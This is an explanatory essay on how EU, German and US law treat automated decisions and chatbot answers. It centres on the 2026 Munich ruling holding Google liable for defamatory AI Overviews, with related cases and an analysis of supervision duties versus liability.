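Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Someone who consented can still ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision, so in that case human review comes afterwards and only on request.

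Regulators still treat a bank's decision as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve", according to the World Economic Forum. They expect the reviewer to have the power to change the outcome and to know enough to judge the whole case.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, applicants couldn't get an explanation from anyone, since the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated and the agency would say it had made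 no decision.

This test depends on how much influence the score has in practice, so a nominal reviewer is less useful to a company. But the test can be hard to apply. If a score points to the right decision 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time, which is close to the 100% agreement of a reviewer who approves everything. A court would therefore have to look at what the reviewers examined and what they did when the score was wrong.

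### US state laws and ordinary chatbots

Some US states forbid decisions by AI alone in particular fields. A California law of September 2026 does so for firing workers. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that prevents companies from offering therapy by AI and therapists from leaving treatment decisions to it. Licensed professionals can still use AI for administrative work, and can use its treatment recommendations if they review and approve them. (Utah is moving in the opposite direction with its prescription pilot, which plans to reduce doctors' checks in stages.)

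None of these laws generally requires a person to check an ordinary chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

| Law | What it covers | Does it reach a chatbot's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems | Only if the chatbot is part of one, such as a tool for screening job applicants |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions with significant effects on a person | Only if the answer in effect decides something about them, such as a loan |
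| California, 2026 | Firing workers | Only if an employer uses the answer to fire someone |
| Illinois, 2025 | Therapy | Yes, if a company offers the chatbot as therapy |

These laws mostly concern decisions that organisations make about people. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice makes the decision themselves, even if the answer is wrong and nobody has checked it. A person who stops taking a medicine because of a chatbot's reply could suffer more harm than one whose loan application is rejected, but Article 22 protects only the loan applicant.

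### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

In January 2026, Google could suggest the search term "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to anyone who typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. Accepting the suggestion brought up an AI Overview that began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, kept demanding money from people who had already paid, and changed its name to avoid being traced. The overview also falsely linked the publisher and a related company to other firms. Six days later, another overview added an accusation of unexpected bills after phone calls that had never taken place. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

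The publishers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and directed the publishers to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The overviews later changed, and one warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm.

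On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) issued a temporary injunction prohibiting Google from repeating most of the claims. Each violation could lead to a fine of up to €250,000. The injunction applied even though the overviews had changed, because Google's system could generate the same claims again.

Neither of the EU laws described above helped the publishers. The GDPR protects individuals, not companies, and the court found that the AI Act would at most have let them complain to a regulator. They relied instead on a company's right under German law to protect its reputation.

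#### Why the overview was Google's own statement

German law treats someone who makes a harmful statement differently from someone who merely helps others find it. Ordinary search engines fall into the second group. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that they become liable only after someone notifies them of a clear violation. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave two main reasons for this: a search engine can't reasonably check every page it links to, and people couldn't make sense of the internet without search engines.

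LG München I found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, and people can navigate the internet using links alone. The overviews also went well beyond listing results by answering the question in their own words, organising the supposed evidence under headings and advising readers on what to do. Above all, they contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the AI system and controlled its algorithms, so the court treated these claims as Google's own.

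Otherwise, the publishers would have had little legal protection. They couldn't sue the linked websites over claims those websites never made. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, it could also have left a plausible falsehood in place. The SCHUFA judgment rests on a similar argument, that a person harmed by a process split between two companies should still have someone to hold responsible.

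#### Why "users can verify" failed

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement doesn't normally free whoever made it from liability. German law already holds newspapers responsible for front-page headlines that make sense on their own, even if the article inside would correct the impression. The overviews were also complete answers, and the court found nothing in them to suggest they might be unreliable.

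The court also pointed out that Google's argument undermined the product. An overview saves little time if everyone has to check all of its links. Browsing data support the court on this point, since people rarely click on the sources an overview cites. A reader who opened the law firm's article might have seen that it didn't mention the publishers, but could still have wondered whether the claims came from another source.

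A prominent warning might have weakened the court's argument that readers had no reason to check. It would probably have helped the publishers less, because disclaimers seem to have little effect on readers.

#### How far the ruling goes

The ruling doesn't require Google to have a person check every overview in advance. These publishers had complained, so the court left open whether a duty to check begins only when someone complains. After the complaint, Google should have compared the overview with its sources, even if the violation wasn't obvious. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is.

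The ruling also protects the people and companies that an overview describes, not its readers. A patient who relied on a misleading range for a liver test would need a different legal claim, because the error harms nobody's reputation. The order awards no damages. It gives Google a reason to fix harmful claims about businesses that can afford a lawyer, but a much weaker reason to improve its answers in general.

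The ruling isn't final. Google said it "plan[s] to appeal" and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors", in a statement quoted in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). It also told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That accuracy rate, if true, is a good reason to keep the product, but it doesn't help a company that an overview has wrongly called a fraud.

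### Other courts

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a different view of the same product (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had objected to overviews that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court rejected its trade mark claim because Google wasn't using the brands in its own advertising. It described the overviews as a new format for search results and said users understand them as summaries of other websites' content.

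The two outcomes are compatible. *KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, argues that an answer is more likely to count as the provider's own the more it evaluates its sources and goes beyond them. The Munich overviews contained an invented connection between companies, while the Berlin ones largely repeated the linked pages. The perfume company also made clear that it wasn't accusing Google of ignoring a complaint.

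The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. LG München I held Google responsible because it controls the algorithms, whereas LG Berlin II found that Google has no decisive influence on what an overview contains. Both descriptions are partly true, since Google designs the system but doesn't choose each sentence. A higher court will have to decide which kind of control determines liability.

Courts seem more willing to hold a company liable when its chatbot gives false information about the company's own business. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW against a cosmetic clinic. The clinic's chatbot had falsely told a visitor that the two doctors who run the clinic were specialists in plastic surgery, and had given them two other specialist titles that don't exist. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously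 and that its training material contained no such claims. But after the complaint, the clinic had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a word filter, and the court took this as evidence that it had enough control to be responsible. The clinic can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the decision is consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision, in which a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline pointed out that the correct rules were elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to believe.

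A US court gave more weight to warnings. In May 2025, a state court in Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the statement hadn't believed it, and ChatGPT displayed warnings that it could make mistakes. By contrast, anyone searching for the shop could have seen the Munich overviews, and some may well have believed them.

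Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging, and adds 2025 decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg to those from Munich and Hamm. The Berlin ruling makes that conclusion seem premature for search summaries. The conclusion is stronger for a company's own chatbot, partly because a clinic already knows its doctors' qualifications, while Google can't know the truth about every business on the internet.

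### What each approach encourages

The best argument for a duty to supervise AI is that it can prevent harm, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards, when money can't undo the most serious harm. Many victims will also never sue. A rejected job applicant may not find out that software misread their application, and a patient may not connect an injury with a wrong answer.

A company can comply with a duty to supervise AI on paper by employing someone who approves nearly everything. It has a reason to give reviewers too little time, because the cost of their time is easy to see and the errors they miss often aren't. According to the World Economic Forum, a regulation can guarantee that a person has the chance to intervene, but not that they can tell when to do so. The Forum recommends requiring a demonstrated ability to override the system. Regulators could test this with planted errors, which would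 make it much harder for companies to pass off nominal review as real supervision.

The best argument for liability is that it lets the company find the cheapest way to prevent harm. The clinic in Hamm stopped its chatbot's false claims with an instruction and a filter, without hiring a reviewer. Google could automatically compare overviews with their sources, use a better model, or show only links for searches about fraud. A liable company has no reason to employ a reviewer for show, because a reviewer who misses every error would save it nothing.

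Liability can also lead companies to withhold useful answers, as Grünecker warns. Suppose an AI summary is worth 10 cents to the average searcher but earns the provider 1 cent. Summaries do an average of 2 cents of harm to other people for one type of search and 20 cents for another. It would be best to show summaries only for the first type. A provider that had to pay for all the harm would show them for neither, because each summary would cost it more than 1 cent. If only one victim in 40 claimed compensation, its average costs would be 0.05 and 0.5 cents, and it would show summaries for both. Liability can therefore produce too few answers or too many, depending on how often victims make a claim.

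The rules of proof can make companies more likely to withhold information. In the Munich case, Google cited negative customer reviews, but the court ruled that anonymous reviews weren't enough to show that the most damaging claims were true. That protects honest businesses from rumours, but it also means a search company may remove a justified warning about a dishonest seller because it can't prove what the seller's customers say.

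A duty to check only after a complaint reduces this problem, since the provider doesn't have to predict which of its many answers will cause trouble. However, an error can do harm until someone notices it and complains. A business can search for its own name, but someone who receives a wrong answer in a private chat may have no reason to suspect it.
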